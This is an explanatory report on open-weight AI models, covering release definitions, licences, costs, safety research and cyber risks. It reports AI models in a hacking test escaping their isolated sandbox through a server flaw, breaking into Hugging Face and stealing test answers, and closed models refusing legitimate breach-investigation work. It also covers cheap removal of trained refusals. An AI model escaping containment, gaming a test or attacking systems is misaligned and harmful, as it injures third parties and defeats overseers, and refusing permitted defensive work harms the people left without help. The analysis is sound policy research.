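# Open release of AI code and models in the debate over safety rules and standards

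## What do AI developers release when they call a model open?

An open AI model is one whose developer publishes at least its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and change it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers can use it only through a chatbot or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are open, to different degrees. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether publishing open models makes AI safer or more dangerous, and about which rules should apply. They disagree partly because they use the word "open" for very different sets of files and permissions.

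A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learns in training, even if the developer releases nothing else. To meet the stricter definition of open-source AI, the developer must also release the code and sufficient information about the data, and let anyone use, study, modify and share all three. Most models that the press calls open source are only open-weight.

### The parts of a language model

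A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training data consists of trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code, followed by smaller sets of worked examples that teach it to follow instructions. Training code cleans and orders this data, feeds it through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. This produces a very large file of weights, which inference code loads to answer users' questions. The accompanying documents usually include a technical report and a "model card" that summarises intended uses and test results. A licence sets out what other people may do with the files and documents.

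Someone with the weights and the inference code can run the model privately, without paying the developer or sending it any data, and can keep using it even if the developer later regrets the release. The training code shows how the developer trained the model and lets others repeat the method on different data. Outsiders need the training data itself to answer some questions confidently, such as whether the model has already seen the questions its developer tests it on, or whose medical records and novels it was trained on. Documentation helps with all of this, but it consists of the developer's own statements, only some of which an outsider can check with the weights alone.

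A few developers also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released 1,707 of them on 30 November 2026 with a family of five small models, according to its *Introducing Olmicro*. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find when in training an ability appears, or to restart training from that point with a different method.

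### Why weights are unlike source code

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary file that a computer can run but hardly anyone can follow. A Linux Foundation report on open-source AI calls published weights "equivalent to compiled binaries". The comparison is right in one respect, which is that weights are also hard to read. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, fill 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They consist of 2.8 trillion numbers at about four and a half bits each, and no line among them corresponds to a rule such as "refuse to help with weapons". Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a model, but they cannot tell how it will behave by reading the file. OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology, gives this as the reason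 why people need information about a model's data as well as access to the model.

The comparison between weights and a binary misleads in two other ways. First, anyone can rebuild a binary from its source code, but weights have no equivalent source. The Open Source Initiative, in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, notes that people wrote the Linux kernel line by line and can reliably rebuild it from its source, whereas a language model acquires its behaviour through training that even its creators find hard to replicate. Training data is therefore not quite source code either. Second, weights are much easier to change than a binary, because people can change them without understanding them.

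People usually change a model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. They collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as ten thousand medical questions with good answers. The training program runs the model on these examples, measures how far its predictions fall from the answers (the loss, L), and calculates what small change to each weight w would reduce the loss. It then replaces w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. A square matrix 7,168 numbers wide, the width of Kimi K3's hidden layers, holds 51.4 million weights. A correction made of two thin matrices, each 16 numbers across, holds about 229,000, less than half a per cent as many. People with modest hardware can therefore adapt models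 that they could never have trained from scratch. Fine-tuning can add a skill, but it can also weaken the refusals that a developer trained into the model.

Distillation copies one model's behaviour into another without altering the original weights. A "teacher" model answers a large number of prompts, and a "student" model trains on the answers. In 2025, DeepSeek used this method to train smaller Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had produced. Distillation also works on closed models, since a customer can collect answers through the ordinary interface. Having the teacher's weights makes it easier, because the student can then learn from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, not only from the token it picks.

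### What the licences allow

Being able to download a model does not give someone permission to use it. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), almost 70 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, have no licence. A cautious company's lawyers would have to treat these models as off limits, though many are probably experiments that nobody else was meant to use. Among licensed models, RedMonk found a marked preference for permissive licences.

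A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. OpenRAIL licences, which some research groups prefer, are permissive in most respects but prohibit listed harmful uses. Other developers write their own terms, and Meta's Llama licence is the best known example. Its conditions, according to EgoistAI's *The AI Open Weights Movement in 2026*, include an acceptable-use policy, a "Built with Llama" notice, and special permission from Meta for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

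Moonshot's licence for K3 restricts nearly every company that would sell access to the model, whereas Meta's clause mostly restricts a handful of giant rivals. The Moonshot licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to the model, or to fine-tuning of it, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company in that business must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have combined revenue, from all sources, of more than $20 million over any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Both conditions exempt purely internal use and use through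 Moonshot or its certified partners.

It is uncertain what these licences apply to. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) argues that weights are data, so a software licence such as MIT suits them poorly and an open-data licence would be better. It calls the matter an untested legal grey area. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights.

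### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. Under this definition, an AI system qualifies as open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. These conditions are the four freedoms of free software, nearly word for word.

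The new part is the list of what a developer must hand over to make the freedoms usable. It includes the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, and the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system. It also includes "data information", enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". How much that involves depends on the data:

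- Data that the developer may legally pass on must be shared.
- For data that is public but not the developer's to redistribute, the developer must list where to find it.
- The same goes for data that others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee.
- Data that nobody may share, such as patient records, needs a detailed description of its origin, scope, selection, labelling and filtering.

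So a model can count as open source even if its developer keeps some of the training data private. Critics object that this makes the label too easy to earn. They argue that without the full data, nobody can reproduce the system or verify claims about its transparency and security. The OSI replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. It says such a rule would exclude all medical models and conflict with laws that permit training on a text but not redistributing it. The OSI adds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data.

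That last reply holds for modifying a model, since fine-tuning needs only the weights and new examples. It is weaker for studying one, because even a careful description of a dataset will not show whether a particular book or test question was in it. The "skilled person" standard is also hard to enforce, because the only conclusive test is to train the equivalent system, which is very expensive for a large model. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries moved somewhat toward the critics. They conceded that the meaning of both "open-weight" and "open source AI" "remains contested" and proposed common terms. According to a summary by the user jomaris on the forum Hacker News, "Weights Available" covers models under proprietary licences and "Open Weights" covers those under open-source licences. "Open Source AI" broadly follows the OSI's definition, except that a developer may hold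 data back only where publishing it is legally or technically impossible. Common usage is looser, and most people would still call Llama an open-weight model.

### The Model Openness Framework

Under the OSI's definition, a release is either open or not. White and colleagues, several of them at or close to the Linux Foundation, proposed a graded framework that divides a release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

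Class III, "Open Model", is the entry level and includes the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. These are enough to use, adapt and redistribute a model, but not to confirm the developer's claims about it. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the evaluation data and the code for training, inference and evaluation, so that outsiders can rerun the developer's tests. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code used to prepare them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

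The classes measure only how complete a release is. The framework is as strict as the OSI about licences. Every component must carry an open licence suited to its type, except the raw training data in Class I, and a model whose weights come with use restrictions gets no class. BLOOM, a large model that an international group of researchers built in the open, counts only as "source-available" because of its OpenRAIL licence. This rule stops a developer from making up for a restrictive licence with extensive documentation, though some will find it harsh, since much more of BLOOM is public than of most models with a permissive licence.

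### Four releases compared

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, is an example of a nearly complete release. Ai2's *Olmo 3* calls the package the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset needed to create and modify the model. The main training set, Dolma 3, contains about six trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, and VentureBeat reports that the licence is Apache 2.0. The table compares Olmo 3 with a model that has a permissive licence, one with use restrictions and one whose licence binds large commercial users.

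| | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama (Meta) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, with checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Supporting libraries only | Fine-tuning examples only | Supporting libraries only |
| Training data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Documentation | Technical report, full data documentation | Technical report | Technical reports, model cards | Technical report, model card |
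| Licence on the weights | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Meta's own | Moonshot's own |
| Who needs further permission | Nobody | Nobody | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Model-as-a-Service companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Limits on purpose | None | None | Acceptable-use policy | None beyond the law |

The models in the last three columns come with nearly the same files. DeepSeek-R1 differs from Llama and K3 in its licence, and Olmo 3 differs from all three because its data and training code are also released. A permissive licence alone does not make a model open source under the OSI's definition. When volunteers tested a draft of that definition on existing models, Mistral's Mixtral failed even though its weights are under Apache 2.0. Llama 2 also failed, while an earlier OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed.

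K3 also shows how much a developer can make public even when the model itself is restricted. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six engineering repositories under MIT or Apache licences, including the code for the model's attention mechanism and the sandbox in which Moonshot trained it to act as an agent. Other laboratories can build on this code without using the weights.

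### Openwashing

Openwashing is the practice of calling a model open, especially "open source", without providing what the term implies. The OSI says it wrote a definition partly to combat this practice, and in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* it criticizes companies that use the name for systems whose licences contain restrictions. White and colleagues make the same criticism and add that most developers release only an architecture and final weights. They attribute some of this to honest confusion, since developers use software licences that were not designed for weights.

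Willison, a programmer who follows model releases closely, credits Moonshot AI with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source". However, the company's *Kimi K3* model card describes the model as the "world's first open 3T-class model", omitting the word "weight".

RedMonk argues that code is either open source or not, but that the openness of AI has to be placed on a spectrum because code is only a small part of an AI system. This seems right as a description, since the table above would be hard to reduce to one word. But laws need a line somewhere. The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, which gives companies a concrete reason to stretch the label. If a developer can claim the exemption while publishing only weights, the public gets neither the documentation nor the other materials that might have substituted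 for it.

### Open-source AI in late 2026

Open-weight models are flourishing. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, over 170,000 of them derived from Qwen, according to a summary of the platform's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The leading open models match the scores of closed ones two to five months later, according to the same report. But about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so a few developers' decisions about their data and training affect a great many products.

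Open-source AI in the strict sense has not shared in the boom. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the OSI asks for. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, the first year in which open-weight models overtook open-source ones. Some of that fall reflects a change in what people download rather than the same developers growing more secretive. In the early years most downloads were of small text-classification and search models, averaging 217 million parameters, whose makers had less to lose by naming their sources.

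In August 2026, after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had warned Washington against restricting open-weight models, James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) broadly agreed with them but argued that releasing weights alone is not enough. "That's not an open model. That's open distribution," he says in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He argues that researchers who have only the finished model cannot study how its training data shaped its cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations, and can only guess from its behavior. He also points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of published research that others could examine. He wants universities to build leading-edge systems themselves and publish everything.

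His best argument is the one about data. The one about the history of research is a stronger objection to closed laboratories than to open-weight ones, since Moonshot published K3's new architecture with working code. HAI's standard is also a little less strict than it first appears. HAI names Class I of the Model Openness Framework but would accept a thoroughly documented, auditable account in place of the training data, which is close to the OSI's compromise.

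Publishing everything does not seem to make a model much worse, but few universities could pay for a fully open model on K3's scale. In Ai2's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as Qwen 3 at the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But K3 is almost ninety times larger than Olmo 3, and a single late stage in improving Olmo 3 used 224 processors for 21 days. The companies that can afford to train a fully open model on K3's scale have so far chosen to publish less.

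## What are the benefits of open release, and how strong is the evidence?

A developer that publishes only a model's weights still gives the public something of value. Supporters of open release say that it makes AI cheaper, lets outsiders do safety research, helps people defend against cyberattacks and makes users less dependent on one supplier. The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Economists have measured prices and usage, while the argument about cyber defence relies heavily on one incident at Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of the people making these claims also sell open models, or the chips and hosting that the models need.

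### Cost and competition

The best-known estimate of what openness is worth concerns ordinary software. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, January 2024), a Harvard Business School working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation, estimates what companies would have to spend if open-source software did not exist. It calculates the cost of hiring programmers to rewrite each of the most widely used packages at the end of 2020, using a standard formula that converts a program's size into months of work. To count the companies using each package, it draws on a survey called Census II and scans of nearly nine million websites, according to *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024).

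The paper estimates that rewriting every open source package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, which counts each package's cost once for every company that uses it. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the paper concludes that they would have spent about 3.5 times as much without open source.

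In *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, the programmer Chad Whitacre (2024) accepts the smaller figure but rejects the larger one, arguing that most companies would buy a replacement from a software firm instead of each writing their own. An appendix to the paper estimates the value in that case at $177 million, about a fifty-thousandth of the headline figure. Whitacre prefers this number, but it looks far too low, since a firm that earned $177 million from the software could not recover the $4.15 billion it cost to write. Another weakness of the headline figure is that programs in a single language, Go, account for more than $5 trillion of it, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. The true value is probably somewhere between $177 million and the headline figure.

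None of these figures applies to AI models. The method estimates the cost of programmers' time, whereas much of the cost of a large model is computing. It also assumes that each company would build its own replacement, but very few companies could train a replacement for Kimi K3, and the rest would rent a closed model instead. Finally, every answer from a model uses expensive hardware, whoever owns the weights, while a copy of a software package costs almost nothing to run.

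Closed models have published prices, which makes open models easier to value than open software. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares open and closed models using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. The data cover May to September 2025 and just under 1 per cent of the market. Weighted by use, open models cost about 16 per cent as much as closed ones and scored about 90 per cent as high on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Open models were cheap because any company with enough hardware can host them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The best open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the leading closed model on GPQA in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025. Yet closed models handled about 80 per cent of the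 tokens and earned about 96 per cent of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers had used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better. Switching to the open model would have saved these customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025 on OpenRouter alone, or 57 to 80 per cent of what they spent there. Scaled up to an estimated market of $35.1 billion, the saving comes to $24.8 billion, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion under other estimates of the market's size and of the overspending. Nagle and Yue also calculated that moving existing users of open models to closed ones would have cost between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

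The reverse calculation is the better guide to what open models saved people in 2025. Customers passed up the $24.8 billion saving, but they lost that money only if passing it up was a mistake. Some may have been paying for reliability, for a supplier they trusted, or to avoid a foreign model, and Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate these reasons from habit. However, their estimate leaves out models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, and whatever other developers learn from a release. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation as well as MIT. His summary for the foundation, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), describes value as "being left on the table", but an advocate would be unlikely to choose the finding that open models had so far saved people so little.

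Customers have since moved quickly toward open models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7 per cent of token traffic in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026 on a gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were also open-weight. The savings must now be much larger than in 2025, although open models' share of tokens overstates their share of spending, because cheap models attract the bulkiest work. Both services also attract developers who are unusually willing to switch models.

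Claims about the quality of open-weight models in ordinary business use come mostly from interested parties. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, told Gillin that these models are almost as accurate as frontier ones on business tasks, but his own company had created the test. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that companies across industry sectors benefit from open-weight models, including through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

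Low prices for users also depend on somebody else paying for the training. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses a statistical model of how developers on Hugging Face decide how open to be. It estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer, so companies must be releasing models for longer-term reasons, which could change. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* adds that if open developers have been distilling closed models, as some closed developers allege, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, part of the saving is a transfer from closed companies to everyone else. Users still benefit today, but closed companies would have less money and less reason to train the next model.

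### Safety research

Someone who can use a model only through a chatbot or programming interface sees only its inputs and outputs, and several kinds of safety research need more than that. Interpretability researchers record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and alter them to see what changes. Other researchers train a model on flawed data to find out how bad behaviour arises. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model to stay available. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that some closed models' performance has changed over time and says that access to weights is often crucial for diagnosing failures.

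*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, is an example of research that depended on access to a model's internals. They looked for where a model represents traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. They asked small Qwen and Llama models the same questions under two sets of instructions, one encouraging sycophancy and one discouraging it. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the non-sycophantic answers from the average for the sycophantic ones. The difference was a direction they called a "persona vector". Adding this vector to the activations as the model wrote, scaled to set the strength, made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model less so.

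The same direction was also useful during fine-tuning. When new training data made a model more sycophantic, its activations moved along v, so the researchers could detect the change by measuring them. Adding v during training reduced the change, apparently because the model no longer had to learn the trait to fit the data. Researchers can't take any of these steps through an ordinary commercial interface.

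This is strong evidence that access to weights makes certain experiments possible, but weaker evidence that safety research needs every new frontier model to be open. Some of the researchers worked with Anthropic, which has the weights of its own closed models, but using Qwen and Llama let others check the result. These models had only seven or eight billion parameters, about 1/350 as many as Kimi K3, and techniques that work on them may not work on the largest systems. K3's weights are public, but few university groups have the hardware to repeat such experiments on it.

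Instead of publishing a model, a company can invite outsiders to study it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to assess how its models had behaved. One of those models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since encrypted, so open release would not have let anyone study it. Outsiders can therefore study more capable models by invitation than through publication. The weakness of this approach is that the company chooses whom to invite and on what terms, although METR and Redwood have agreed to publish their terms.

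In *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article for the World Economic Forum, Hrant Kostanyan calls safety that nobody can independently verify "a bet". Kostanyan works at Reflection, which develops open models. He is right that weights let outsiders repeat a developer's tests, but a model that passes those tests may still behave badly in situations they do not cover.

### Cyber defence and the Hugging Face breach

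In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could break into computer systems. It wanted to measure the most they could do, so it had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left off the filters its products use. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment where the models could install software packages through an intermediary server but had no direct access to the internet.

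They found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and began attacking its systems on 9 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Over the following weekend they stole credentials, moved through several of the company's internal clusters and took test solutions from its database. The attack ended on 13 July after roughly 17,600 actions, most of which had failed.

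Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then investigated what the intruder had done. They first submitted the attack logs to closed frontier models through commercial interfaces. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. A later company report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

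Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models had carried it out, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own.

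Some retellings overstate the open model's role. Kostanyan writes in an article for the World Economic Forum that Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 "to deter the attack", but the company reports using the model to investigate it.

The case does show that safeguards on leading closed models can block urgent and legitimate work, and that an open model was good enough to replace the closed ones. A few other people have reported similar refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI refused a team's requests for security work. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, triggered Anthropic's safeguards when he asked about new configuration options in git, a common tool for managing code.

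These anecdotes cannot show how often refusals hinder defenders, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The breach also doesn't show that attackers prefer open models, since the intruder was a set of closed models with their safeguards turned down. Hugging Face writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Hugging Face earns its money from open models, and in September Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on, bought the company for nearly $13 billion.

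Government policy was also partly responsible for the refusals. In June the Trump administration had blocked the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the administration forced companies to limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. So one remedy is for closed developers to loosen the limits for people they have reason to trust.

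OpenAI already had a scheme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who verify their identity a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists malware analysis and sorting vulnerabilities among the permitted tasks, while credential theft and attacks on other people's systems stay blocked. Reading an intruder's logs seems much closer to the permitted work, so the scheme would probably have covered most of what Hugging Face needed. But Hugging Face joined it only after the breach, and the models that had refused its requests belonged to Anthropic, which runs a separate Cyber Verification Program. A company that first applies during an attack may not be approved in time. In August, OpenAI made enrolling less important by offering its cyber models through security firms that many organisations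 already use, as described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it did not send the logs, or the stolen credentials in them, to another company. Any form of trusted access would have required it to do so. If the staff had used OpenAI's scheme, they would have sent this evidence to OpenAI without knowing that its models had just broken in. Self-hosting also takes preparation, since the victim needs suitable hardware and people who know how to use it. Hugging Face had both, and advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can host themselves before they need it.

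### Control and independence of supply

Open models can serve organisations that can never send their data to an outside company. CSIS argues that the US Department of Defense could run open models on its own systems, and let contractors adapt them with classified information, without certifying an outside model developer. Several contractors could then compete to maintain the same system, which is difficult if one company controls the weights. CSIS compares weights to the technical drawings that mechanics need to service an aircraft. The US Army considered such access so important that it rejected a bid for a new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion cheaper, because the bidder had not met its requirements for an open design. The comparison is sensible, but CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and recommends that the department collect data on the costs.

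Customers of closed models can lose access suddenly, as happened in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said it could not reliably apply such a rule and shut off both models for everyone, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order, which they said had weakened the country's cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States.

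The interruption was short, as access to Fable had returned by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use it. It is still the best evidence for this benefit, because a government did cut off foreign customers, and a company running downloaded weights on its own computers would not have been affected.

Kostanyan, who describes closed models as rented and open ones as owned, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88 per cent of the requests that American companies' finished products send to language models. An outage, a price rise or a change of policy at one of them would affect many businesses. Open models reduce this danger, but their downloads cluster on a few popular models, so a flaw in one of those would also spread widely. Its developer could not fix the copies that other people already hold.

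Governments outside the United States have the strongest reason to care about withdrawal, and the low price also matters to poorer countries. Open weights also let governments adapt a model to languages that large companies serve badly. In 2025 AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese and Filipino. How much poorer countries can gain depends on their hardware. A government without its own data centres has to rent computing power, often from a foreign company, and that company's home government can interfere, as the June order shows. With an open model, the government renting the computing power can at least move to another host and keep the same weights, including any changes it has paid for.

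Owning the weights gives a user only temporary independence from the developer. A downloaded model keeps working, but it falls behind unless somebody publishes a better one, which may come with stricter terms, as K3's licence shows. The user also still depends on chip makers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its processors. Nvidia was among the companies that signed a joint letter in favour of open weights that July. Its interest does not make the argument about independence wrong, but a country that wants to run its own models will probably still have to buy processors from Nvidia or one of a few competitors.

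## What risks does publishing weights add?

Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of a model, which protects criminals as well as ordinary users. Most of the public evidence about the danger concerns hacking, because government institutes and security firms have run the same tests on open and closed models. Much less is public about biological weapons, or about what open models have contributed to real attacks.

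### What a developer can no longer do

The developer of a closed model controls every copy, so it can keep correcting mistakes after launch. Publishing the weights removes some of the developer's ways of doing this and makes the rest less effective.

| Control | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse in customers' requests | The developer sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
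| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Anyone running a private copy can leave the filters out |
| Account bans | The developer can shut out a customer who misuses the model | A banned customer can download the model |
| Patches | A new safeguard reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a safer version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can delete its own files but nobody else's |
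| Trained refusals | Customers can try to talk the model round but cannot edit its weights | Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals cheaply |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard in the table that is part of the model. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it announced a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. People who download GLM-5.3 get only the training, and they can undo it. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China put the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

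Many attackers would not need to remove a model's safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Professional security testers write exploits too, so these tasks did not look openly malicious.

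Companies that host open models for paying customers can still filter requests, but they do not always do so. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on web browsers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that no provider, including Z.ai, blocked the researchers. They had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would.

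Publication is also permanent, which matters most when a developer has underestimated its model. The firm Lyptus Research measures models by how many hours a human would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks of about 3.1 hours when allowed two million tokens and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If people discover a jump like this after launch, the developer of a closed model can tighten access, while the developer of an open model can only warn people.

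### How far open models trail at hacking

The harm a permanent release could do depends on what the model can do and how long defenders have known such a model was coming. The capability lag measures this warning time. If an open model released in June performs as well as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most detailed public measurement in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models in two kinds of test.

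One test used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or working out what a piece of compiled software does. AISI chose them from its full set of 96 so that it could compare the results with earlier models' results. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

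The narrow tasks test separate skills, whereas a real intruder has to combine them over many hours. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

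AISI concludes from these results that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range effectively describes only GLM-5.2, since V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. A defender concerned about the best available open model can ignore V4-Pro's longer lag.

V4-Pro was much cheaper to run, though. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's runs achieved less, so a fairer comparison uses only the narrow tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed.

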